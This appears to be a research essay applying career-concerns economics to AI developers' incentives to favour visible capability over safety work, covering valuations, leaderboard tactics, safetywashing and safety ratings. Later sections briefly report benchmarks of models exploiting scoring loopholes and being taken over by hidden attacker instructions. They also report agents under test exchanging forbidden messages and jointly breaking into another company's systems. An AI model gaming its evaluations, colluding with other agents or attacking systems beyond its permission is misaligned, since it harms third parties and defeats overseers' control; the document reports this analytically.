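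Some evidence from business suggests that people drop work nobody rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on American makers of electronic components, which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty measuring each person's sales. Anderson also found that companies relied more on their own staff where work other than immediate selling, such as promoting new products, was important. People in the trade claimed that independent representatives spent no time on such work. This is evidence of how companies organize sales, but only indirect evidence of how salespeople divide their time.

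Nobody seems to have measured *k* for an AI developer. A first step could be to track the time spent on each kind of test when a competitor's release suddenly makes speed more valuable. If the time falls for one kind but not for another, the first probably competes with capability work and the second probably doesn't.

### When outsiders look at only one task

The two-task formula treats *R*ₐ and *R*ₛ as fixed numbers. They may depend on what outsiders expect the developer to do, and then the developer can neglect a task even if outsiders can see its results perfectly.

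Drawing on work with Dewatripont, Tirole (1993) showed in *The Internal Organization of Government* how this could happen to a public official. In his example, a result equals ability multiplied by effort, so it reveals talent only if the official has tried. If outsiders expect no effort, they ignore the result, so the official gains nothing by trying. If they expect effort, they judge the official's talent by the result, so the official has a reason to work. With average ability at 1, the discount factor at 0.9 and the disutility of effort at half its square, the same official might put in 0.95 units of effort or none, and neither the official nor outsiders would be making a mistake in either case.

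With two tasks, the same logic can lead everyone to concentrate on one. Tirole imagines students who can study mathematics, Latin or both. The subjects are equally hard and equally valuable to society. If universities select students by their mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Their Latin grades then reveal little about their talent, so universities have good reason to keep ignoring them. Similarly, if investors ignore safety work when they judge AI developers, developers could neglect it, and their safety work would then reveal too little about their talent for investors to start considering it.

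An official may also split his effort evenly between the tasks if outsiders give both results equal weight. He does so only because he is indifferent between the tasks, so the slightest private preference for one makes him put all his effort into it. Outsiders then change how they judge him, and the arrangement collapses. A flat contract has the same weakness, although here the official's reputation depends on both tasks.

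In another of Tirole's examples, the official strictly prefers to put all his effort into one task, which gives him the best chance of succeeding at it. An untalented official would fail at both tasks, so one success proves talent and a second adds nothing. A developer whose model solves a famous mathematical problem may be in this position, because few people would doubt the developer's talent afterwards, whatever its safety record. The official might still work on both tasks if succeeding at both were the main sign of talent. Customers who refused to buy a powerful model without good evidence that it was safe would push developers toward working on both.

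*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) develops the argument for government agencies. It finds that officials have weaker incentives when they pursue several missions than when they specialize, and that the problem is worse when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing. Tirole's earlier paper explains why: outsiders who don't know what an official was trying to do won't give full credit for a success or full blame for a failure. Agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy.

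A public project that wants a model to be both capable and safe gives its developer two missions by design. This weakens the developer's incentives, but it might not reduce safety. If investors couldn't tell how much of the developer's effort had gone into capability, a good capability score would earn the developer less, and in the two-task formula a smaller reward for capability means more safety work. The project might well accept getting a less capable model for its money.

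Tirole takes his examples of what agencies neglect from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Wilson observed that CIA intelligence officers worried too little about counterintelligence, and that admirals who had made their careers on aircraft carriers wouldn't press hard for minesweepers. These are an experienced observer's judgements rather than measurements, but they show that a strong sense of mission can lead people to neglect other work. Tirole thinks a law or a forceful leader can settle which mission everybody expects, so a project's founding treaty could help settle it even when developers are paid a flat fee.

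That would work only if outsiders could also see the results, which Tirole lists among his conditions for effective career concerns. Outsiders rarely see safety effort, and a treaty that declared safety to be the mission wouldn't by itself make it visible.

### Conspicuous work at someone else's risk

The developer's choice may also affect who bears the losses when something goes wrong. *Rewarding Idleness* (Canidio and Gall, 2018) studies employees who can choose between a visible task, such as launching a product or starting a merger, and a hidden one. Everyone sees whether the visible task succeeds, and talented employees are more likely to succeed at it. The hidden task reveals nothing about the employee, and in the basic model it amounts to staying idle. Sometimes the visible task isn't worth the risk to the company, and only the employee knows when.

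Suppose a launch has an even chance of earning the company $10 million or losing it $20 million, for an average loss of $5 million. Success would add $6 million to the later pay of the employee who decides whether to launch, while failure would leave her no worse off because she had no better offers anyway. She gains $3 million on average, so she goes ahead. If she also received the company's gains and covered its losses, she would lose $2 million on average and would not launch. But employees without savings can't cover such losses, so their employer does.

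Canidio and Gall cite Perlow and Porter's four-year experiment at the Boston Consulting Group as evidence that career concerns distort such choices. People there believed they had to be available around the clock to get ahead. The experimenters made teams of consultants take a full day or an evening off each week, without email. The consultants resisted strongly, but later reported more open communication and a better product for the client. That fits the idea that they had been working partly for show, but the improvement is self-reported, and people can resist time off for other reasons, such as fear of letting a client down.

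Employers in the model can make the quiet task more attractive with bonuses for not acting or perks such as swimming pools and game rooms, but they don't always want to. If an employee has a proven record or low expected ability, the employer sets incentives so that she picks the conspicuous task only when it is worthwhile. Promising employees in between gain so much from showing their talent that restraining them would be too expensive, so the employer lets them do the conspicuous task every time. According to Bar-Isaac and Levy, competition between employers motivates workers more, because they can move to another firm, but it also makes firms less willing to give them tasks that reveal their ability.

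The model's assumptions fit an AI contractor unevenly.

| Assumption in Canidio and Gall's model | An AI developer on a flat contract |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees whether the conspicuous task succeeded | Fits, unless the project keeps results secret |
| The worker knows better than the employer when that task is a bad bet | Fits, since the technical teams know the model best |
| The worker does not pay for losses | Fits in part |
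| The employer can see which task the worker chose | Fits a pause in training, but not the care taken in testing |
| The quiet task produces nothing | Does not fit, since safety work is valuable |

The last mismatch matters least, because Canidio and Gall report that their results carry over when the hidden task is productive. Their example is university teaching, with research as the visible task. In their view, young academics may even teach too much, because teaching keeps them from showing how good they are at research. A project that kept its developer from producing visible results could have a similar drawback, because governments would learn less about which developer to hire next time.

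The comparison with Canidio and Gall's employee is harder to draw for losses. Under cost reimbursement, the project pays for the work even if the AI system turns out badly, much as the employer does in their model. But unlike the penniless young employee, a large AI company has assets that a court could take and a business that a scandal could damage, so it would bear much of the cost of an ordinary accident. It could not cover the cost of a catastrophe, because no company can pay out more than it owns. The comparison is therefore closest for the worst accidents, which a public project would most want to prevent.

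An AI project has a harder problem than the employer in Canidio and Gall's model because it can see less of what the developer does. The employer in the model can write a contract that pays for choosing the quiet task. An AI project could similarly keep paying a developer who pauses training, because a pause is easy to verify. But it couldn't pay for a careful search for deception in the same way, because a perfunctory search takes place in the same offices and produces much the same paperwork.

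The model also assumes that the employer wants only profit, but the people running a public project may want publicity too. Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra (2014) studied agencies whose heads care about the benefits to society but also about the public image they gain from high-profile cases, and whose staff choose between difficult major cases and simple minor ones. The head of an AI project who has to defend its budget every year could be similarly tempted to seek publicity. Such a client might be delighted with a developer that neglected safety to produce a spectacular result.

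## What AI developers gain from a visible capability result

How much a developer on a flat contract gains from outsiders when it produces a spectacular result depends largely on who owns the model.

### Sales, credit and know-how

When a developer releases its own model, it earns revenue from selling access, outsiders think better of its ability to build the next one, and its staff learn new skills. If a project owned the model instead, the project would receive that revenue. The developer would still get the credit, as long as the project published the result and named the developer, and its staff would remember most of what they had learned.

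Suppose a new model would normally add $10 billion to a developer's market value, with $6 billion coming from expected sales of that model, $3 billion from a better reputation and $1 billion from know-how. If the project owns the model, the developer doesn't get the $6 billion, but the other $4 billion still depends on how capable the model is. Secrecy would also remove the $3 billion gain from reputation, but the developer would keep the know-how, which improves its later models even if outsiders never hear of this one.

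In practice, nobody can tell from a share price how much of it reflects reputation and how much reflects revenue. The two are also closely linked, because investors value a good reputation mainly for the sales they expect it to bring. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue that would justify the prices investors paid for OpenAI in March 2026 and Anthropic in May. If investors want a 15 percent return and the companies eventually keep 25 percent of revenue as free cash, OpenAI would need about $1.3 trillion a year by the tenth year and Anthropic about $1.5 trillion. With a 10 percent return and a 40 percent margin, the figures fall to $347 billion and $386 billion. OpenAI was taking in about $24 billion a year at the time.

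In the more demanding case, roughly three quarters of each company's value comes from cash that would arrive after the tenth year. Nobody can observe those sales now, so investors have to guess whether the developer will still be good at building models in the late 2030s. Capability results are among the few pieces of evidence they have. Peterson adds that his calculation can't establish what investors actually expected.

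Without sales, outsiders have less evidence of a model's quality, because customers can't judge it by using it and investors can't watch its revenue. If the project kept the model to itself, outsiders would have only the published results, which they might reasonably discount. But if the project ran the tests and vouched for the scores, outsiders might trust them more than a developer's own figures. In Holmstrom's formula, a less noisy result brings a larger reputational return, so a project that tested capability honestly and published the scores would strengthen the incentive it was worried about.

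The credit for a result doesn't go only to the company, and the people who reward it don't all see the same things.

| Who receives the credit | Who rewards it | What those people can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | Investors | Published scores, and sales if there are any |
| The company as an employer | Recruits | Published work, and what friends on the staff tell them |
| The company as a bidder | Governments and large customers | Published scores and their own trials; the project also sees the work itself |
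| Its leaders | Investors and governments | The announcement and the company's record |
| Its researchers | Competing employers | Papers, credits and the word of former colleagues |

A single result may matter less for winning later contracts than for the other rewards. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. A strong record presumably helped all four qualify, but the one with the best model at the time didn't get a higher ceiling.

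### A valuation beside a fee

OpenAI's fundraising illustrates the sums involved. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, and in September it reportedly sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI cut its target as investors grew more worried about spending on AI infrastructure, and that the first $11 billion had arrived by 6 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, puts the round at $15 billion.

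According to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*, the new valuation excludes the money OpenAI was raising, while the March valuation included the money raised in that round. Comparing the two therefore implies a gain of about 47 percent for people who already held shares in March.

On 19 November, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to sell shares to the public. The offer price implied a value of $1.5 trillion. The share price implied about $2 trillion when trading opened and about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

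If a public project hired OpenAI for work with an estimated cost of $10 billion, the fixed fee would be $1.5 billion at the legal ceiling of 15 percent. One percent of OpenAI's valuation is $8.5 billion at the March figure and $12.5 billion at the November figure. A rise of 0.12 percent from the November valuation would be worth as much to shareholders as the entire fee.

The comparison is useful mainly because the fee limits what the project can threaten to withhold. It does not show that a capability result raises a developer's valuation by 1 percent, or even by 0.12 percent. But suppose a landmark result would raise OpenAI's value by 1 percent, and moving people from safety to capability would increase the chance of one from 50 to 60 percent. Shareholders would gain $1.25 billion on average from the move. To deter it with the fee alone, the project would have to be almost certain to notice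 the move and take back nearly the whole fee.

The 1 percent in this example should also exclude sales of the model itself. If half the rise in value came from those sales and the project owned the model, the shareholders' average gain would fall to $625 million.

Effects of this size would be hard to detect. Anthropic's value fell by about $260 billion from open to close on its first day of trading, roughly 15 times the size of a 1 percent effect.

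### What share prices do after a release

The clearest share-price jumps after a model release have been at two small Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CNBC's *Zhipu leads rally in Chinese AI stocks, surging 30%* reported that Zhipu's shares rose 30 percent in February after it released its GLM-5 model. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5 approached one of Anthropic's best models on coding benchmarks, but CNBC could not verify this. MiniMax's shares closed 25 percent higher on 16 February, days after it upgraded its own model. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg in The Business Times' *MiniMax shares surge 25% as optimism over Chinese AI firms grows* pointed to the new model's benchmark scores.

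These are large movements, but they may partly reflect other events. China's premier had just called for wider commercial use of AI, developers were competing for users before the New Year holiday, and both stocks had been rising sharply since January. The releases were also products, so investors who bought Zhipu's shares may have been expecting sales of GLM-5 rather than drawing conclusions about Zhipu's talent.

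A competitor's result can also reduce a developer's value. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares prices around that release, in January 2025, with prices around the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, that scored close to the best American models. Between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 35.1 percent and MiniMax's fell 17.1 percent. Until then, Zhipu had made the highest-scoring model with freely available weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model. Futures on OpenAI's shares, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges although the company was still private, fell 5.0 percent, and Anthropic's fell 1.8 percent.

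Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have large other businesses, lost only about 1 percent, and Xiaomi gained 3.9 percent. This suggests that a project's choice of contractor matters, because a result could affect most of the value of a specialist such as Anthropic but a much smaller part of the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

However, Alphabet fell 6.5 percent over the same days, more than either set of futures, so Taboga's figures don't fully fit the pattern. He treats them as descriptive, not causal. Over the same period, investors were also revaluing semiconductor companies, firms were publishing earnings, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Few people trade the futures, so their prices may carry little information.

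A larger event study gives firmer evidence on a different question, which is how model releases affect the share prices of companies exposed to AI. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, sorted public companies by how closely their share prices moved with growth in the use of AI. In the five-day window around releases by frontier developers, the most exposed companies did 1.7 percent better than the least exposed. After adjusting for other influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9 percent and statistically weaker. Investors evidently learn something from frontier releases, but most of these companies didn't build the models, so the study can't show how much credit the developer gets.

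The one attempt to measure how developers' own share prices respond to benchmark records is too weak to be conclusive. Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an unsigned web study, counted 392 records and compared share prices with what the wider market would predict. Google's shares did 2.4 percent better than expected around its records. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the study used Microsoft's, which did 1.3 percent worse than expected. The summary concludes that records don't affect share prices, although the study's table marks both effects as statistically significant. The study also counts each record separately, so a model that breaks five records at launch appears as five events, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

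A better test would use results that earn a developer credit but don't come with a product, such as a mathematical proof from a model it has no immediate plans to sell. If the developer's shares reliably rose after such announcements, investors would probably be rewarding what they had learned about the developer. Anthropic's listing makes such a study easier, although detecting an effect as small as 1 percent would require many announcements.

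### Leaders and researchers

A small rise in a company's value can be worth a lot of money to the people who run it. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A 1 percent rise would bring the seven of them about $1.5 billion, as much as the whole company would earn in fees on the $10 billion project. The seven also have more say than anyone over how Anthropic divides its staff and computers.

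Most researchers own far less, and their own reputation matters more to them. Meta's recruitment drive in 2025, which followed a disappointing reception for its Llama 4 models, was an unusually public example of what such a reputation can be worth. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta that month with two colleagues, denied that they had received such bonuses. Both Altman and the people who accepted Meta's offers had an interest in how the offers looked.

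The best evidence that visible results mattered is a staff memo by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which the press published at the end of June. Zuckerberg introduced 11 recruits and described most of them by the well-known models they had worked on. He called Shengjia Zhao a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, for example, and Jack Rae a technical lead on Google's Gemini. He didn't mention safety work in any of the descriptions. The memo was meant to excite employees, so it may not give his real reasons for hiring these people, but it shows which achievements he expected to impress staff.

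One case suggests that a researcher's pay can depend on both reputation and bargaining. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Deitke had led work on Molmo, an openly available model that handles images as well as text, and had won a prize at a leading conference. Those achievements may explain why Mark Zuckerberg called him, but not why the offer doubled, since his record had hardly changed between the two offers.

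It is also unclear from the offers whether Meta was paying for reputation or for scarce skill. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and an employer would pay a great deal for one of them even if the public had never heard of the model. Meta may also have wanted particular techniques, or a group of people who already worked well together. In the career-concerns model, a famous result raises pay because it is evidence of skill, so one would expect a high salary after a famous result under either explanation. Telling them apart would require comparing researchers of similar skill whose work had received very different amounts of publicity.

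Competing employers also have sources that investors lack. A researcher who moves between developers can tell the new employer which former colleagues are good. So if a project kept its results secret, its researchers might still gain a reputation within the field, even if the company gained none with investors.

### How developers shape what outsiders see

Developers influence their reputations partly by choosing which tests to publicise. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported results on the ARC-AGI puzzles in the public documentation for their models, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Developers also decide when to announce a result and whether to release the model at all, sometimes for safety reasons.

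Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the more helpful one. The votes produce a score much like a chess rating. A lead of 100 points means users are expected to prefer the higher-ranked model about 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Singh and colleagues then submitted several versions of models to the real leaderboard and found that this could give an advantage even when the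 versions were identical or nearly identical.

Testing several identical copies of a model can produce a higher best score through luck alone. Suppose 10 copies all deserve the same score, but chance moves each copy's measured score up or down, typically by 20 points. The highest of the 10 scores will be about 31 points too high on average. Outsiders could subtract the 31 points if they knew that the developer had tested 10 copies. If they don't know, a developer that tested one copy will look worse, on average, than an equally good competitor that tested 10.

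Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation was flawed. They argued that a developer that chooses to submit more versions isn't being unfair to one that submits fewer, and that choosing the best of several different models is not the same as inflating a score. The latter is a fair point if the versions differ in quality, since the winner may then deserve its high score and private testing has helped the developer find a better product. But it doesn't rebut the finding about identical versions, and the testing helps outsiders only if the developer releases the winning version. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. That version reached second place in April 2025. The released version ranked far lower when Arena tested it, and Arena tightened its rules.

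In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind competed over the timing of their announcements about that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI said on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had marked the answers. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with marks from the Olympiad's own graders. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had waited because the organisers had asked AI developers to let experts verify the results and the students receive their applause first. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait until the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

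The two companies' models had done equally well, so the dispute was about who announced first and who had proper certification. OpenAI also said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. It evidently saw value in announcing the result long before it could sell access to the model. Part of that value may have been the prospect of later customers, but OpenAI would have had a similar reason to publicise a result it achieved for a government.

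The third case concerns the software that connects a model to a test, which developers call a harness. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the ARC-AGI series, puts a model into simple games without giving it the rules. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which organises the series, published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The higher score cost less to produce, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

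OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher score, 99.9 percent, and claimed that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that there is almost no room left to improve on it. A table compared the score with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, with two changed settings that OpenAI said better matched real use and did not specifically target the test. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It recommends using the standard harness to compare developers, so that every model faces the same conditions.

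Both scores are genuine, and even 62.7 percent was eight times Sol's score. With the other harness, the ratio appeared to be about 13 to one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the larger comparison spread widely, and acknowledged that the site's own launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the different harnesses.

In Holmstrom's model, outsiders recognize this kind of presentation and adjust for it. Journalists on launch day apparently didn't. Investors with billions of dollars at stake have more reason to read the footnotes, so the press coverage can't show that OpenAI's presentation raised the company's value. But it suggests that a developer can gain at least some publicity from the way it reports a score, without improving its AI.

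### Prestige or usefulness

Customers and investors may care much less about records than developers' announcements suggest. OpenAI raised money in November, after Astra had set some of the field's most impressive records, but had to accept a lower price than it had sought in September. Its revenue may have mattered more. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, roughly 50 percent more than in the second. Sales growth that fast might be enough to raise a company's value by 47 percent, even without a record on a puzzle benchmark.

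Taboga's earlier case supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had begun using the model and independent analysts had examined it. Companies that supply chips and data centres lost the most, because R1 seemed unusually cheap to train and run. Investors seem to have reacted more to its cost than to its benchmark scores. Taboga also argues that large companies can protect their sales through distribution, customer trust and the difficulty of switching to a competitor. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers temporarily because it didn't have enough computers to serve them.

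Many customers can also judge models for themselves. Borri and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models, and found that 70 percent of its users used models from at least two providers. Such customers can give each model the work it does best and ignore the leaderboard. They are not typical, though, since people sign up to OpenRouter partly to use several models, and it handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use.

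But revenue doesn't fully explain the prices investors pay. Peterson calculates that OpenAI's March valuation was about 35 times its annualized revenue, while Anthropic's in May was at most about 20 times. Investors may have thought OpenAI had better prospects, but the two companies may also count sales through cloud providers differently. Peterson offers the ratios only as rough context.

Outsiders' preference for useful products doesn't remove the reward for capability. If they believe that a developer that can build an excellent model for the project will later build excellent products for them, a capability result still raises the developer's value. But the preference does change which results matter. A record on an obscure puzzle might bring the developer almost nothing, while good evidence that the project's model could run a company's accounts for a month without supervision might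 bring it a great deal.

A famous developer may also have little left to prove, because career concerns fade as outsiders become surer of its ability. The price movements fit this pattern loosely. Zhipu and MiniMax, which were new to the stock market, rose and fell by tens of percent, while the futures on OpenAI and Anthropic moved by 5 percent or less. But a small percentage of a very valuable company can still be a large sum. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion after Kimi K3. A 30 percent rise at that level would be worth $9 billion, the same as a 0.72 percent rise at OpenAI's November valuation.

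## Whether safety work earns a reputation of its own

Customers, governments and recruits may care about safety and still barely reward developers for working on it, because they can't observe the work directly. They have to judge from other evidence which developers have done it.

| What outsiders might go by | How closely it follows safety effort | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| The effort itself | Exactly, but only the developer's staff see it, and perhaps the project | At once |
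| Published safety research | Loosely, since developers choose what to publish | Months later |
| A safety rating | Loosely, since raters depend on what developers disclose | Up to half a year later |
| A record without accidents | Hardly at all over a few years | Years later |

An accident-free record is the most obvious evidence that a developer is careful, but also the weakest. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in any year, a careless one has a 10 percent chance, and outsiders start out thinking a given developer is equally likely to be either. They should raise their estimate that it is careful from 50 percent to 51 percent after one year without an accident, and to 63 percent after ten. They would learn more from an accident in the first year, which should lower the estimate to 33 percent, but a third of the developers they blamed for such accidents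 would be careful ones that had bad luck.

The reward for care can therefore be small even when a good reputation is valuable. Suppose a developer known to be careful would be worth $3 billion more than one known to be careless, and a year of full care would cut a careless developer's chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. Avoiding an accident saves the developer about 18 points of reputation, worth $540 million, so the year of care earns it about $27 million on average. If that care costs $50 million, the developer won't take it for the sake of reputation alone.

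### What developers publish

Research papers appear sooner than accidents, and they carry the developer's name. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and included a paper if it was on a company's site or its first author worked for one of the companies. They found 80 papers and used each one's title and abstract to assign it to the best-fitting of 11 research areas.

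Almost two thirds of the papers were about training models with human feedback (31) or working out what happens inside a model (19). Another ten dealt with keeping models reliable on unusual inputs, and nine with testing for dangerous abilities. Only one presented a simple demonstration of a misbehaving model, built for study. No paper dealt specifically with the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or with keeping control of a model that might be working against its developer.

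Delaney and colleagues considered reputation, regulation and usefulness as motives for safety research. They thought a company with a reputation for safety would probably attract better staff and more customers, and would be less likely to suffer an embarrassing accident. Training chatbots on human feedback helps a company's reputation because it keeps them from insulting people, and it also makes them more useful. Debate, a method in which two models argue in front of a human judge, did less for reputation because developers weren't yet using it in products. On this reasoning, outsiders reward safety work mainly when they can notice its effect on a product.

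This was a judgement about motives, and Delaney and colleagues had no data on what reputation was worth. They also left out the companies' values, because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of research area. The pattern they found would look much the same if reputation didn't matter and companies published whatever safety work they needed for their products.

Paper counts can also understate effort, because companies may hold back research that would help competitors or attackers, and six weeks spent testing one model may never lead to a paper.

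Nobody seems to have repeated the count, and the field has changed a lot since 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected without outside money: demonstrations of misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They left control of untrustworthy models off that list, although it had no papers either. By 2026 at least one safety rating of AI companies covered control, and its reviewers gave Google DeepMind some credit for committing to monitor its own models.

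### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark score could be better evidence than a paper count if it rose only when developers worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks meet this condition. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on safety benchmarks, and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

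Scores on two benchmarks of alignment, which here means giving people the answers they prefer, correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, a public vote whose rankings developers later influenced through private testing. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Training compute predicted the two alignment scores about as well as capability did.

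A developer could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher alignment score and advertise it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If outsiders rewarded such scores, part of the apparent reward for safety would be a second reward for capability, worsening the imbalance in the two-task formula.

These two benchmarks are easy to criticize, since people tend to prefer answers from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues included them because many developers treated alignment with human preferences as a safety goal. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, and they recommended that every new one be published with its correlation. A benchmark with a low correlation could still be measuring something irrelevant to safety.

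More recent tests measure narrower kinds of misbehaviour. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs itself instead of relying on developers' own figures. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of cases, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Another measures how often an attacker's hidden instructions take over a model. They succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against an open Nvidia model.

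Customers can act on gaps this wide, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the gaps will start a "race to the top". Without a calculation like the one in *Safetywashing*, though, customers can't tell how much of each gap comes from safety work and how much from capability. Developers could also tune their models to these tests, as they do to others. And the tests measure only how a model behaves, which is part of what a project would want to know. For example, a developer that spent a month looking for hidden deception and found none would not score any higher for that work.

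### A rating and its effect on conduct

The broadest attempt to make safety visible is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), issued twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each one a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

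Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's grades partly measure openness. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company that does poor safety work from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. A developer could therefore raise its grade by publishing more about work it already does, without putting more effort into safety, though the added disclosure may be worth encouraging.

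The 2026 edition also shows how rough such a rating can be. Its reviewers thought OpenAI had the broadest risk assessment of any company, and a few weeks later OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. One break-in doesn't prove the grade wrong, since a good developer can still have an accident. The reviewers had also found a relevant gap in OpenAI's testing. By the company's own account, outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely for some time, so nobody independent had examined the risks of that early use.

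The best evidence that the rating has changed what companies do concerns disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. It might have done so in response to its earlier grade, but the approaching American and European legal deadlines would have been reason enough to write one.

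Most of the remaining evidence points the other way. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, four received a lower grade and only Meta received a higher one, although two new indicators and a new reviewer may have affected the comparison. More importantly, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Several had made their precautions depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the companies some bad publicity, but they evidently thought that keeping the promises would hurt them more.

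It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's good safety grade has contributed to its commercial success. The three companies with the highest grades also make some of the most capable models, and customers could be choosing them for that alone. Separating the effect of safety from that of capability would require comparing developers with similar models and very different safety records.

### A break-in, a withheld model and calls to slow down

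The break-in happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages that OpenAI had meant to prevent. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on interactions between AI systems and had expected companies to have little reason to write any. The danger arose in a neglected area, though more research might not have prevented the attack.

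OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, which began in July, was about 50 percent higher than in the second. Demand for Anthropic's products was rising too, and its revenue grew 45 percent over the same three months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the incident, so the figures rule out only a very large loss of customers. Mowshowitz, an industry commentator, attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter mainly to disappointment with some of its models and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers were still choosing between the companies based on their products two months after the most public accident in the industry's recent history.

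Revenue also doesn't measure how people other than customers reacted. A recruit may have turned down an offer, or an official may have decided to watch OpenAI more closely, and neither decision would appear in the quarterly figures.

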